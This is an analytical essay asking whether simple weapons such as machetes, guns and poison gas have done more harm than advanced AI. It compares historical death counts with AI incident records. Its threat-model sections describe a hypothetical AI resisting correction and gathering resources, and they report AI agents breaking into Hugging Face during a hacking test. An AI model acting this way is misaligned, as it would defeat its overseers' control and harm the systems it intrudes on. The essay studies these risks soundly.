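# Are simple weapons a greater danger than advanced AI? How to judge the comparison

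## The argument that simple weapons are worse than advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do work which would otherwise take human thought and to the branch of computing that builds them. For more than a decade, scientists and heads of technology companies have warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill people on an enormous scale. Michael Shermer, the publisher of the magazine *Skeptic*, questioned some of these warnings in a 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. They included Elon Musk's claim that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and the physicist Stephen Hawking's statement to the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, issued a one-sentence statement, reprinted in Fortune (2023), that reducing the risk of extinction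 from AI should be "a global priority alongside" work on other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

One way to doubt warnings about advanced AI is to compare it with weapons that involve no computing. People have killed one another with swords and machetes for centuries, and armies have used poison gas. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 seized airliners with box cutters. No advanced AI has killed people in comparable numbers. On this view, worry about a future superintelligent machine is misplaced, and anyone who wants to prevent mass killing should look first at the simple weapons that killers already have.

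*Simple weapons*, such as swords, machetes and box cutters, are cheap, long known and usable with little training. Poison gas fits this description less well because making a nerve agent such as sarin takes trained chemists. The choice of examples matters to the argument, and published versions tend to use others, including assault rifles and nuclear weapons.

### What the warnings concern

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize both terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, because that is what most people in the public debate have in mind. The wider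 sense is more useful here because it includes a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI might bring about such a disaster. In the first, people cause the harm, by accident or on purpose; deliberate harm is called *misuse*. They cite an experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily got it to propose thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The dangers of poison gas and AI are therefore not entirely separate. The second is *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The argument is that designers find it hard to state exactly what they want a machine to do, so a very capable machine may end up pursuing something slightly different. Whatever its goal, the machine will achieve more of it if it keeps running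 and gathers resources, so it has a reason to resist correction. If it is much cleverer than its designers, it may succeed.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, attributes the danger from a runaway machine to indifference rather than hatred, and compares it to the indifference of road builders who destroy an anthill in the path of a motorway. Many people find even this version far-fetched. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks they make a mistake when they go on to dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. In his view, the more basic danger is that a superintelligence would give power to whoever has it and make it easy for people to create dangerous technologies.

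As of October 2026, AI capabilities are rising fast, but superintelligence remains hypothetical. The systems now in use can do real damage. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the break-in in an investigation published that August. An intrusion like this is far less harmful than a massacre, let alone human extinction.

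### Four claims in one

The comparison with simple weapons sounds like a single thought. It contains at least four:

1. Simple weapons have done more *documented harm* than advanced AI, meaning deaths, injuries and damage that have occurred and that the record allows us to trace to a cause.
2. The danger lies in the user of a tool, and the sophistication of the tool adds little to it.
3. A danger without a record of harm deserves little weight.
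4. Attention and money should therefore go to the known dangers.

Each of these claims can be wrong independently of the others. A count of deaths is evidence only about claim 1. Someone might accept that count, agree that a sword needs someone to wield it, and still think it reckless to ignore a danger merely because it is new. Someone else might reject claim 2 but still accept claim 4, because they think nobody yet knows how to spend money usefully against a machine that does not exist.

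*The Really Dangerous Tech is Really Old*, a 2021 blog essay, is mostly about claim 1. It lists technologies that do people serious harm, with the date each appeared: sarin in 1939, weaponised anthrax in the 1930s and 1940s, the assault rifle in 1944, the atomic bomb in 1945, and cluster bombs during the Second World War. It says the assault rifle has killed more people in the last fifty years than any other weapon, but gives no figure. It presents inventions of the past sixty years as mild by comparison.

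But an old weapon is not necessarily a simple one. Sarin and the atomic bomb came out of the most advanced chemistry and physics of their day, so a person worried about AI could cite the same list as evidence that the worst weapons come from frontier science. Any ranking of this kind is also biased toward older weapons, because a rifle design from the 1940s has had about eighty years in which to kill people and a technology from 2020 has had six. The assault rifle is the essay's strongest example for the simple-weapons argument, because it is now cheap and widespread, works in any condition, and continues to kill without any new invention.

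The essay also lists technologies that hurt people without anyone intending it, such as leaded petrol, which damaged children's brains, and the refrigerant gases that thinned the ozone layer. These examples don't fit claim 2 well if the dangerous user is supposed to be malicious. The essay's brief discussion of AI argues that no machine reproduces itself and every machine serves some human purpose. It adds, as a joke, that machines that do what they want are called industrial accidents, which everybody frowns on. But people who fear loss of control are afraid of roughly that kind of accident, on a much larger scale.

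The cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2016) states claim 2 most plainly in *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, where he traces the deadly possibilities of AI to human malice and carelessness. Shermer holds a similar view. In an article for Skeptic written after the release of ChatGPT, he argues that programmers would have no reason to give a machine anger or fear unless terrorists did so for their own ends, which would be "a human nature problem, not a computer nature issue." The same article quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly on the first stone hammer, which its owner could use to kill a neighbour or build a shelter. Kelly is optimistic because each new tool brings a new choice, and he considers the extra choice itself a small good. But he also says that technology amplifies the power to do harm along with the power to do good. If so, the tool matters a great deal, and claim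 2 holds only in the weak sense that a tool does nothing until somebody makes or uses it.

### Shermer and the missing record

The bluntest statement of claim 3 is in Shermer's 2017 column, which cites "the zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions" as a reason for calm. A companion article from the same year, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat*, opens with a list of earlier alarms, from overpopulation and asteroid strikes to nanotechnology and Vladimir Putin. The list also includes thermonuclear war. That entry is a reason to doubt the method, because hardly anyone would infer from eighty years without a nuclear war between great powers that such a war is no threat. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reproduces the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of remarks that AI researchers will come to regret. One of them is the crudest form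 of claim 3: machines have never killed millions of people, so by induction they never will.

Most of Shermer's case, however, does not depend on the historical record of simple weapons. His first reason in the 2017 column is that every AI doomsday scenario requires a long series of conditions, all of which must be met. He takes the list from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering. People must build an AI equal to a human; the AI must come to understand how it works; it must succeed in making itself superintelligent; it must start, by accident or malice, to consume resources; and people must fail to switch it off.

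This argument is sound but limited. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the probability is 59 per cent. We can therefore infer very little from the number of steps until someone estimates how likely each one is. Winfield's "improbable" is such an estimate, but it comes without numbers. The chain also leaves out misuse, since a group that uses an AI to design a poison doesn't need one that improves itself.

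He also argues that a machine cannot want anything without feelings, and that a machine with feelings would learn to fear punishment and so behave. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to strike its target. Torres has the stronger argument, because pursuing a goal, in the sense that matters for safety, only requires selecting actions that bring the goal about, and quite simple devices do that. But the reply shows only that an unfeeling machine *could* be dangerous, not that one will be.

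The disagreement about time is harder to settle. Shermer expects progress to come in small steps, with "time enough to see it coming" and to reprogram a machine that goes wrong. Torres answers that AI differs from technologies such as cars because an AI might build a better AI, which would then build a better one, until the steps were no longer small. Asked how probable this is, Torres says no one really knows. In his 2017 column, Shermer also relied on the observation that AI was developing much more slowly than people had predicted. That observation no longer holds, so anyone using his argument in 2026 will have to base it on what people would do with a warning, because they can no longer count on slow progress to provide one.

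### Why the record does not settle the spending

Even if claim 1 is true, it does not follow that attention and money should go to simple weapons ahead of AI. The *expected harm* of a danger is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possibilities. Suppose one danger reliably kills 100,000 people a year, and a second has never killed anybody but has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing a billion. (These figures are invented and are not estimates for machetes or AI.) The first danger has killed far more people, but the second has ten times the expected harm, at a million deaths a year. If the second danger's yearly chance were one in 100,000 instead, its expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year, and the first would be ten times worse.

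So the comparison depends on a probability that a count of past deaths does not supply. The sceptic can only get from claim 1 to claim 4 by adding something like claim 3, a rule that lets past harm stand in for future harm. The rule is good for dangers that recur often and in much the same way, but the dispute is about whether it works for a machine that nobody has built.

Even a correct ranking of dangers by expected harm would not settle where money should go. Money should go where the next unit of it prevents the most harm, which is its *marginal value*, and that may not be the largest danger. If another million dollars would save five lives when spent on the larger danger and fifty when spent on the smaller, it should go to the smaller. The 2021 essay notes that almost all of the worst old technologies are now heavily regulated. That might mean that the cheap improvements have already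 been made. It might equally mean that regulation works and that more of it would save more lives, above all from rifles, which the author thinks are too widespread for international control. People who worry about AI face the same problem, because the claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't show where the next million dollars should go unless someone can estimate how much that money would reduce the danger.

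A second argument for claim 4 starts from claim 2. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premises are that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice, that reducing these failings will reduce the threat, and that we have good reasons to reduce them anyway. It concludes that there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a machine takes over. Swoboda and colleagues find this last step the weakest, because people can work on both problems at once and may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If a defender insists that any disaster can be traced back to some human lapse, the first premise becomes true of every technology and gives no guidance on what to do about AI in particular.

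### Harmless, or less urgent

Readers of this debate often confuse the claim that AI is harmless with the claim that it is a lower priority than something else. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) draw a similar distinction between denial, meaning dismissing the dangers, and scepticism, meaning accepting some danger but doubting its extent. The distinction is fair, though they are firmly worried about AI risk themselves and treat most objections in their survey as errors to correct.

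Most of the sceptics discussed here accept that AI poses some dangers. The 2021 essay ends with two new technologies likely to be dangerous, both closely tied to AI: mass surveillance by networked cameras and machine learning, already used against the Uighurs in Xinjiang, and drone soldiers, which will get cheaper. Love expects machines to put whole classes of workers out of a job for good, but when it comes to survival, wants people to concentrate on climate change and weapons of mass destruction. Shermer grants that AI is "not risk-free" and recommends a paper from the Center for AI Safety whose four headings include malicious use and rogue AIs. Cal Newport's more recent *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* presents the Hugging Face attack as a sample of what to fear in the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk," and describes that mayhem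 as worrying and entirely avoidable.

The claim that AI is harmless and the claim that it is less dangerous than machetes or nuclear war call for different answers. One well-documented injury is enough to refute the first, but even a hundred would not show that AI is the greater danger. To settle that, both sides have to estimate how likely and how large the future losses are, and what spending could do to reduce them. Yampolskiy tries to avoid this comparison by arguing that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other great problems, so work on AI safety indirectly serves them too. This will persuade only people who already expect a superintelligence fairly soon, and most of those who would rather spend the money on preventing machete violence do not. The Center for AI Safety's statement makes a weaker claim than Yampolskiy does. It places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and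 a person could sign it while believing that simple weapons will kill more people this year than AI will.

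## Counting deaths from swords, machetes, guns and poison gas

Nobody could count all the people killed with simple weapons. Most killers in history kept no records, and many chroniclers of the killings wanted to impress somebody. But historians have cases, some of them well documented, in which very many people died and simple weapons played a part. These cases are enough to test the first half of claim 1, that the documented harm from simple weapons is large, as long as we are clear about what we are counting.

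### What a count has to decide

A count has to assign each death to a weapon, which is hard when more than one contributed. Suppose soldiers with rifles keep a crowd inside a church while other men kill the people inside with machetes. A tally of wounds would assign every one of those deaths to the machete, although many of the victims would have run away if nobody had been pointing a rifle at the door. The box cutters used on 11 September 2001 are even harder to classify, because the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people but the blades themselves killed very few. The most defensible rule is to count the deaths each weapon caused directly, and then to say what other weapons contributed.

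Hunger and disease usually kill more people in a war than weapons do, so including them can change the answer. The philosopher John Gray (2026), in *The dark side of the Enlightenment*, puts the deaths in the Russian Civil War at 7 to 12 million, most of them from malnutrition and infectious disease. The historian David Edgerton, in *Killing*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, gives a total of 1.7 million for Cambodia under Pol Pot between 1975 and 1979. Enforced starvation was the main cause, and by one estimate the regime executed about 200,000 people, or 12 per cent of the total. A measure of how dangerous armies and dictators are should include the starvation, but a measure of how dangerous rifles and machetes are should leave most of it out, unless AI's indirect harm is counted too.

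Deaths can be counted as a total or as a share of the population alive at the time. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends using the share in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argues that a person who wonders how violent an age was wants to know the chance of becoming a victim. If only totals mattered, he adds, a country would become worse as its population grew, even if its murder rate never changed. By his reckoning, at least nine atrocities before the twentieth century may have been worse than the Second World War. The journalist Elizabeth Kolbert objected that the war lasted six years and the Mongol conquests nearly a century. Pinker replied that she should have measured the amount of killing rather than its speed.

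The choice of measure changes which event looks worse. Suppose the Mongols killed 40 million people over about a century, and the Second World War killed 60 million in six years. Suppose also that the world's population was perhaps 400 million in the Middle Ages and 2.3 billion in 1940. By total deaths, the war was one and a half times as bad. By share of the world's population, the Mongols were almost four times as bad, since they killed 10 per cent and the war killed less than 3 per cent. By deaths per year, the war was about twenty-five times as bad.

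Pinker is right that a rate means little until we know how long it lasted. But for a comparison with AI, deaths per year has the advantage that old weapons don't rank higher just because they have been in use longer. A comparison is suspect if it uses totals for swords and yearly figures for software, or if the writer chose the measure after seeing which one gave the desired result.

### The Mongol conquests

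People who want to show what armies can do without modern weapons often cite the Mongols. Genghis Khan and his successors conquered much of Asia and part of Europe in the thirteenth century, and popular accounts say they killed 40 to 60 million people. Wikipedia's article *Destruction under the Mongol Empire* traces the claim to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Critics have complained that many of the atlas's population estimates lack a solid basis.

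McEvedy and Jones placed 35 million of the deaths in China, where the recorded population fell steeply. Historians disagree about why officials listed fewer people. According to *Destruction under the Mongol Empire*, Frederick Mote blames a breakdown in record-keeping. Timothy Brook thinks the Mongols forced much of the population into serfdom, so many people disappeared from the census while still alive. William McNeill and David Morgan attribute most of the decline to the Black Death. If Mote or Brook is right, many of the 35 million did not die, and if McNeill and Morgan are right, disease killed most of them.

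Researchers commonly estimate the toll of a disaster by subtracting the population afterwards from the population before. *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, by Gaddy and Gargiulo, critically reviews this method. It is weak in the Mongol case because any error in either total becomes an error in the number of dead. The method can fail even for nineteenth-century wars. Estimates of Paraguay's losses in its war of 1864 to 1870 run from 7 to 69 per cent of the population, as the blog essay *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology* points out. The essay also criticises Matthew White, whose list of history's worst atrocities Pinker adapted, for ranking the wars of the conqueror Timur ninth without new sources.

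Contemporary accounts describe people dying by the sword, but their numbers are less reliable than the census figures. The Persian scholar Juvayni wrote that 50,000 Mongol soldiers were each ordered to execute twenty-four citizens of Urgench, a city in Central Asia. Modern scholars consider the resulting total of 1.2 million logistically implausible, according to ZME Science (2014). Juvayni wrote for the Mongol state, and the Baku Research Institute's *Long Live Mongol Iranzamin* describes his history as propaganda that exaggerated the dead by millions to make resistance look hopeless. Genghis Khan's grandson Hulagu claimed at least 2 million dead at Baghdad, but historians do not take the number at face value because he was boasting to a French king whom he wanted as an ally, as W. W. Norton's *The Mongol Transformation of Afro-Eurasia* explains.

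History Revealed's *The brutal brilliance of Genghis Khan* warns that medieval chroniclers sometimes multiplied their figures by ten. Dividing both claims by ten, which is only a guess at the right correction, gives 120,000 deaths at Urgench and 200,000 at Baghdad. Those would still be enormous massacres, but the numbers are far below 40 million.

Even with a reliable total for the Mongol conquests, we couldn't say how many people were killed with swords. Mongol soldiers relied heavily on the bow. They also besieged and burned cities, wrecked the farming around them, and catapulted diseased corpses over the walls. No surviving source divides the dead between blades, arrows, hunger and plague. We can therefore document very few deaths from Mongol swords, though the real number was surely large. A sceptic about AI who opens with Genghis Khan is citing the largest death toll available, but the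 evidence for it is among the weakest.

### Rwanda in 1994

The evidence from Rwanda is far better because survivors later went from family to family asking who had died and how. Over about a hundred days from April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of the Tutsi minority and of Hutu who opposed them. The Online Encyclopedia of Mass Violence's *Rwanda* gives a range of 500,000 to a million deaths. The working paper *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* identifies the main killers as ordinary civilians who used crude weapons and often knew their victims.

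In *Machetes and Firearms*, the economist Philip Verwimp (2006) studied which weapons the killers used. His data came from IBUKA, an organisation of genocide survivors that tried to name every victim in Kibuye, a western prefecture with about 7 per cent of Rwanda's people. Between 1996 and 1999, about two hundred interviewers visited surviving families, both Tutsi and Hutu. They recorded 59,050 Tutsi dead, roughly four-fifths of the Tutsi who had lived there. Where they could, they also noted each victim's age and occupation, the date and place of death, and the weapon used.

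Machetes killed 31,117 of these people, or about 53 per cent. Clubs killed another 17 per cent, guns and rifles 15 per cent, and grenades 2 per cent. Swords killed 79 people. The killers also used hoes, spears and pickaxes, drowned people, and buried them alive. For about 7 per cent of the victims, the weapon is unknown or unrecorded. Among the victims whose weapon is known, firearms killed 17.7 per cent (Verwimp counts grenades as firearms).

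Firearms killed a larger share of victims in large massacres than these averages suggest. Verwimp defined a large massacre as the killing of at least a hundred people in one place in less than three days, though he also included the killing in the Bisesero hills, which went on for months. About 44 per cent of the victims whose place of death he could establish died in these massacres, and in several of them firearms killed 60 to 80 per cent of the victims. At the Gatwaro football stadium, the killers fired machine guns into a crowd they had locked inside. After allowing for age, occupation, date and home district, he found that a victim in a large massacre was about 30 percentage points more likely to have died by a firearm than a victim elsewhere. Victims with jobs outside farming were also about 13 percentage points more likely to have died this way, and young adults were more likely to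 than children and the old.

Verwimp attributes all this to a shortage of ammunition. The regime wanted to kill as many Tutsi as possible, so it saved its bullets for packed buildings and for people who might fight back. Machetes were already widespread; a 1984 survey found at least one in 83 per cent of rural households. In 1991 the army's chief of staff, Colonel Nsabimana, had proposed a gun for every ten households. When it became clear there would be too few guns, he suggested that civilians learn to use machetes, spears, swords and bows.

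Most of the victims were killed with machetes, but the killers also used firearms, and the state planned the operation. We can't tell from the data how many people would have escaped or resisted if nobody had had a gun, because the interviewers recorded how each person died but not who had blocked the road. Rwanda is therefore not proof of what machetes do by themselves, since the attackers at Gatwaro also had machine guns.

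Few massacres have left a record this detailed, but the data have other faults, most of which Verwimp points out himself. The interviewers had no statistical training, and collection went badly in two of the nine communes. They recorded the date of death for only 43 per cent of the victims. They did not list Hutu victims, or women who were raped and later died of AIDS. But most of the people they questioned were Hutu and had no reason to inflate the number of Tutsi dead.

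Edgerton gives lower figures for the whole country, with 38 per cent of victims killed by machete, 17 per cent by club and 15 per cent by firearm. If most of the remaining 30 per cent are people whose cause of death is unknown, machetes account for about 54 per cent of the known cases, which is close to the result from Kibuye. Taking 38 per cent of the lowest death toll and 53 per cent of the highest gives a rough national range of 190,000 to 530,000 people killed by machete in about a hundred days. This is the best-supported large estimate for any bladed weapon.

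### Old technology in a century of inventions

Edgerton uses Rwanda to argue more broadly that people who write the history of technology tend to focus on inventions, so they notice a machine when it is new and lose interest by the time most people are using it. A history of twentieth-century killing written this way would feature insecticides, nerve gas, the atomic bomb and the lethal injection, but would miss much of the killing, which was done with older tools. Slaughterhouses went on cutting the throats of cattle with knives. Whalers in the 1920s and 1930s killed more whales than ever with a nineteenth-century harpoon gun, after poison, gas and rifles had failed to do better. The guillotine had one of its busiest periods under the Nazis, when Hitler reportedly ordered twenty.

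His most important example is the Holocaust, in which he points out that small arms, engine exhaust and hunger were the major causes of death. Many people instead picture an industrial process, with a special gas and large crematoria, because they are thinking of Auschwitz. Four mobile squads, the Einsatzgruppen, and their local helpers shot about 1.3 million Jews in eastern Poland and the Soviet Union. At Chelmno, the first extermination centre, the Germans began by killing roughly 1,000 people a day in three lorries filled with exhaust fumes. At Chelmno, Sobibor, Belzec and Treblinka, which all used carbon monoxide from engines, they killed around 2 million people in total, by a count at the high end of historians' estimates. Edgerton says the advantage of this method was that it spared the squads from killing people face to face, not that it was faster.

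To support this, he points out that in the interwar years, four slaughterhouses in Uruguay could kill a million cattle a year with poleaxes and knives. Killing 2 million people in a year was therefore well within the reach of much older technology.

Edgerton's evidence for the importance of old weapons is strong, but "old" in his sense covers more than "simple" does here. It includes 1941 rifles and lorry engines, which came out of modern factories. The Rwandan machetes were simple, but they still had to be ordered in bulk. Importers brought in about a million in 1993, roughly one for every three males in the country, at less than a dollar each. Edgerton considers the killing something new, because machetes had never before killed so many people so quickly. This helps the sceptic, since it shows that a familiar farm tool can still do harm on a vast scale. But it also shows a problem with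 relying on past counts, because a count of machete deaths made in 1993 would not have helped anyone foresee the killing that followed.

### Mass-produced guns

A basic rifle is a simple weapon today by any fair reading of the definition, but it was not always one. *The Killing Age*, by the historian Clifton Crais, covers the period when guns became cheap, reliable and common, which he dates from about 1750 to the early 1900s. He calls this period the "Mortecene", an age of death and killing.

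Early firearms were poor weapons. Jacobin's *What Was History's Deadliest Era?* retells Crais's story of the Portuguese adventurer Francisco de Almeida, who tried to seize some of the Khoekhoe people at the Cape of Good Hope in 1510. His men had to prop up their guns to aim them, and rain put out the burning wicks that fired them. The Khoekhoe drove the men off with poisoned arrows. In *The Killing Age with Clifton Crais*, Crais told Peter Moore that the flintlock musket was much better. Birmingham made muskets in large numbers a century before Henry Ford made cars, and traders took them around the world. Crais compares the pace of invention in those years to the pace today, including in AI.

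In Crais's account, European traders sold guns to African warlords on credit, the warlords used the guns to capture people, and the debts pushed them to capture more. Bartholomew Steer, in a review also titled *The Killing Age*, gives Crais's ranges as 10 to 36 million people enslaved and a population loss of 19 to 48 million. Neither range measures how many people were shot. The enslaved were alive when their captors sold them, though huge numbers died later on the march, on ships and on plantations. Population loss can also include people taken overseas and children who were never born.

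The Emory History Department's *Q&A with Clifton Crais about 'The Killing Age'* quotes Crais as writing that the new ease of killing eliminated "tens of millions of people" worldwide. Steer's summary of the book instead gives hundreds of millions of deaths from the violence and chaos that warlords caused. The lower figure is safer to attribute to Crais because it is in his own words, but the tenfold gap between the two descriptions makes the total weak evidence. The total also includes famines in India, which, on Steer's reading, Crais blames mainly on the indifference of colonial governors.

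Gray makes a different criticism of the book, that it leaves out killing by revolutionaries and communists, including the Terror in France, the famine Stalin engineered in Ukraine, and Mao's Great Leap Forward. This is partly fair as a criticism of a history of modern violence, although Crais told Moore that he was writing about violence and economic growth, and that the bloodshed from 1914 to about 1970 had no equal. The omission matters less for a count of deaths by weapon, because most of the tens of millions of victims died of hunger. Including them would greatly raise the century's death toll but barely change the number of deaths by gun.

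Crais does establish that making weapons cheap and common can change the world as much as inventing them. Better sources on current gun deaths estimate that firearms kill from 200,000 to about 250,000 people a year outside war. *Global Deaths from Firearms*, an article on the website of the gun-rights advocate David Kopel, quotes an older estimate by the researcher Wendy Cukier of more than 500,000 deaths a year, which includes deaths from military weapons. None of these totals separates assault rifles from pistols and shotguns, so they cannot confirm the 2021 blog essay's claim that the assault rifle has killed more people in fifty years than any other weapon. They do show that guns kill at least as many people every year or two as machetes killed in Rwanda at the low end of the range.

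### Poison gas

Poison gas has killed fewer people in battle than its reputation suggests. Armies first used it on a large scale in the First World War, starting with chlorine in 1915 and later adding phosgene and mustard gas. Historians usually put gas casualties at about 1.3 million, of whom about 90,000, or 7 per cent, died. More than half of those deaths were Russian, and Russia's records were poor. Without Russia, the share of gas casualties who died falls to around 4 per cent. Gas killed about one in a hundred of the 9 to 10 million soldiers who died in the war. That figure leaves out men who died of damaged lungs years later, whose number is unknown, but artillery still killed far more soldiers than gas did.

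Gas killed far more people when the victims could not escape and had no masks. The Germans used Zyklon B, a commercial form of hydrogen cyanide, to kill lice in clothing throughout their camps, and at Auschwitz they found that it could kill people too. They turned two houses into gas chambers and later changed the plans for some large morgues to make more. Edgerton puts the deaths at Auschwitz-Birkenau at around 1 million, most of them from gas, and stresses how badly the supposed death factory worked. The crematoria often broke down, and the guards burned many bodies in open pits with firewood. Zyklon B thus killed roughly ten times as many people as all the gas used in the First World War. Engine exhaust, which no chemist had to design, killed perhaps twice as many as Zyklon B.

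On 20 March 1995, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on five underground trains in Tokyo during the morning rush hour. The attack killed thirteen people, or fourteen counting a woman who died of her injuries in 2020, and sent thousands to hospital. The sect had money, trained chemists and its own production plant, yet lone attackers with rifles have killed more people on several occasions.

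Death tolls from gas vary too much to support a general statement about how deadly it is. Sarin is far more poisonous than carbon monoxide, yet carbon monoxide killed about 2 million people and sarin killed thirteen in Tokyo. The difference came mostly from what the killers controlled. The Germans had a state, railways and prisoners, and could repeat the killing every day, whereas the members of Aum had a few bags of impure liquid and had to flee. Treaties and the fear of retaliation have also kept armies from using gas as often as they could have.

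### Whether gas is a simple weapon

The gases of the First World War did not meet the definition of a simple weapon when they were new. Chlorine was a common industrial product by 1915, but turning it into a weapon took leading chemists, a large chemical industry and specially trained troops. Nerve agents fall more clearly outside the definition, because making them still takes trained chemists. A chemist at the German firm IG Farben discovered them in the 1930s while researching insecticides.

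Engine exhaust meets the definition. Anyone with a lorry can produce it, and people knew long before 1941 that carbon monoxide kills. Zyklon B is borderline. It took a chemical company to make, but a camp could buy it as a pesticide and use it with little training. American states had been executing prisoners with the same gas since 1924, by a method Edgerton calls simple.

Listing "poison gas" beside swords and machetes as one weapon would therefore be a mistake. Engine exhaust supports the sceptic's case much better than sarin or mustard gas, which came from advanced science. Leaving out all the gases of the First World War removes about 90,000 deaths from the sceptic's count, a small share of a total in the millions. Engine exhaust and Zyklon B account for far more, about 3 million deaths between them, and most of those came from exhaust, the simpler method.

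### The counts side by side

The first half of claim 1 holds even without counting deaths from gas or Genghis Khan's conquests. There is good evidence that the Einsatzgruppen's guns and Rwanda's machetes together killed at least 1.5 million people, and ordinary gun deaths add at least 200,000 every year. The doubtful cases could raise the total by tens of millions, but nobody can say how much of that increase is due to the weapons. In the table below, confidence covers both the number of deaths and the share due to the weapon.

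| Case | Deaths | Period | Weapon's share | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongol conquests | 40–60 million commonly cited; true figure unknown | About a century from 1206 | Unknown for blades; the total may include plague, famine and people who merely left the census | Very low |
| Africa in the era of the gun and slave trades | Population loss of 19–48 million, which is not a count of deaths | About 1750 to the early 1900s | Unknown for guns | Very low |
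| Gas in the First World War | About 90,000 | 1915–1918 | About 1% of military deaths | Moderate; Russian figures are weak |
| Shootings by the Einsatzgruppen and their helpers | About 1.3 million | Mostly 1941–1943 | Nearly all by small arms | High |
| Chelmno, Sobibor, Belzec and Treblinka | Up to about 2 million | Mostly 1941–1943 | Mostly engine exhaust | High for the method, moderate for the total |
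| Auschwitz-Birkenau | About 1 million | 1940–1945 | Mostly Zyklon B | High |
| Cambodia under Pol Pot | About 1.7 million | 1975–1979 | About 12% executed, with guns, hand tools and plastic bags | Moderate for the total, low for the share |
| Rwanda, whole country | 500,000–1 million | April–July 1994 | Machetes 38% or more | High for the scale, moderate for the share |
| Rwanda, Kibuye prefecture | 59,050 recorded Tutsi victims | 1994 | Machetes 53%, clubs 17%, guns and grenades 17% | High |
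| Tokyo underground | 13 or 14 | 20 March 1995 | All by sarin | Very high |
| Guns outside war, worldwide | 200,000–250,000 a year | Recent decades | All by firearms, of every type | Moderate |

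## Counting the harm AI has done so far

The second half of claim 1 is that advanced AI has done less documented harm than simple weapons. If "advanced AI" means superintelligence, this is true by definition, because no superintelligence exists. We need evidence to judge the claim only if we count the systems people use now, and the total then depends heavily on which ones we include.

### What counts as harm from AI

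Most definitions of AI include driver assistance, which steers and brakes a car while a person supervises, as well as military software that helps to choose targets, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and agents. A count limited to agents would contain almost no deaths, while deaths in war might dominate a count that included targeting software. One incident database also has an entry for Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people there. Attributing even a small part of that toll to the software would produce a figure far larger than any other for AI, although the alerts did not cause any buildings to collapse.

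The rule for simple weapons was to count the deaths each weapon caused directly, and then to say what else contributed. Applied strictly, this rule gives chatbots and targeting software a toll of zero, because only a machine that moves, such as a car, can kill anyone directly. In October 2025, for example, an 18-year-old in Wales killed his mother with a hammer after asking a chatbot whether a hammer or a knife was better suited to murder. Under the rule, her death counts as one from a simple weapon, because the hammer caused it and the chatbot at most contributed. A fair count should therefore also list the deaths to which AI may have contributed, and label them as such.

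Separating harms by cause also helps. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing something that conflicts with what people wanted) and systemic risks, which come from the way AI changes a whole society. Past harm can be divided more simply into misuse, loss of control and malfunction, in which a system does its job badly. A fake video that tricks a pensioner out of her savings is misuse, and a car that fails to detect a cyclist has malfunctioned. No death in the public record is a clear case of loss of control, though some events of 2026 resemble it.

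### What the incident databases measure

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. By the end of July 2026, its entries were numbered up to 1,618. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorts the 148 newest entries into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, and political manipulation, with 25. Another 19 entries concern errors in court filings, news articles and other formal records. Bodily injury is most likely in two groups: vehicles, robots and other machines (18 entries), and chatbots and violence or self-harm (11). But some entries in these groups involve no injury, such as one about a robotaxi that drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix.

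The number of entries is a poor measure of harm because all entries count equally but differ greatly in severity. One covers a system that reportedly skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona. Another covers a deadly American strike on a primary school in Iran.

The entries are also a poor guide to how often harm happens. Atherton warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors happened to research. The newest batch contains many cases from Kosovo because he saw reports of faked media around an election there and searched the local news for earlier cases.

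Reports of harm are increasing. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that incidents in the database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October the total for 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. TechRound gives 346 entries for the whole of 2025, with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) as the largest group. But the increase could come from more harm, more use of AI, or more journalists writing about it. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs its own monitor of AI incidents, notes that media coverage of incidents has grown but has become a smaller share of all AI news.

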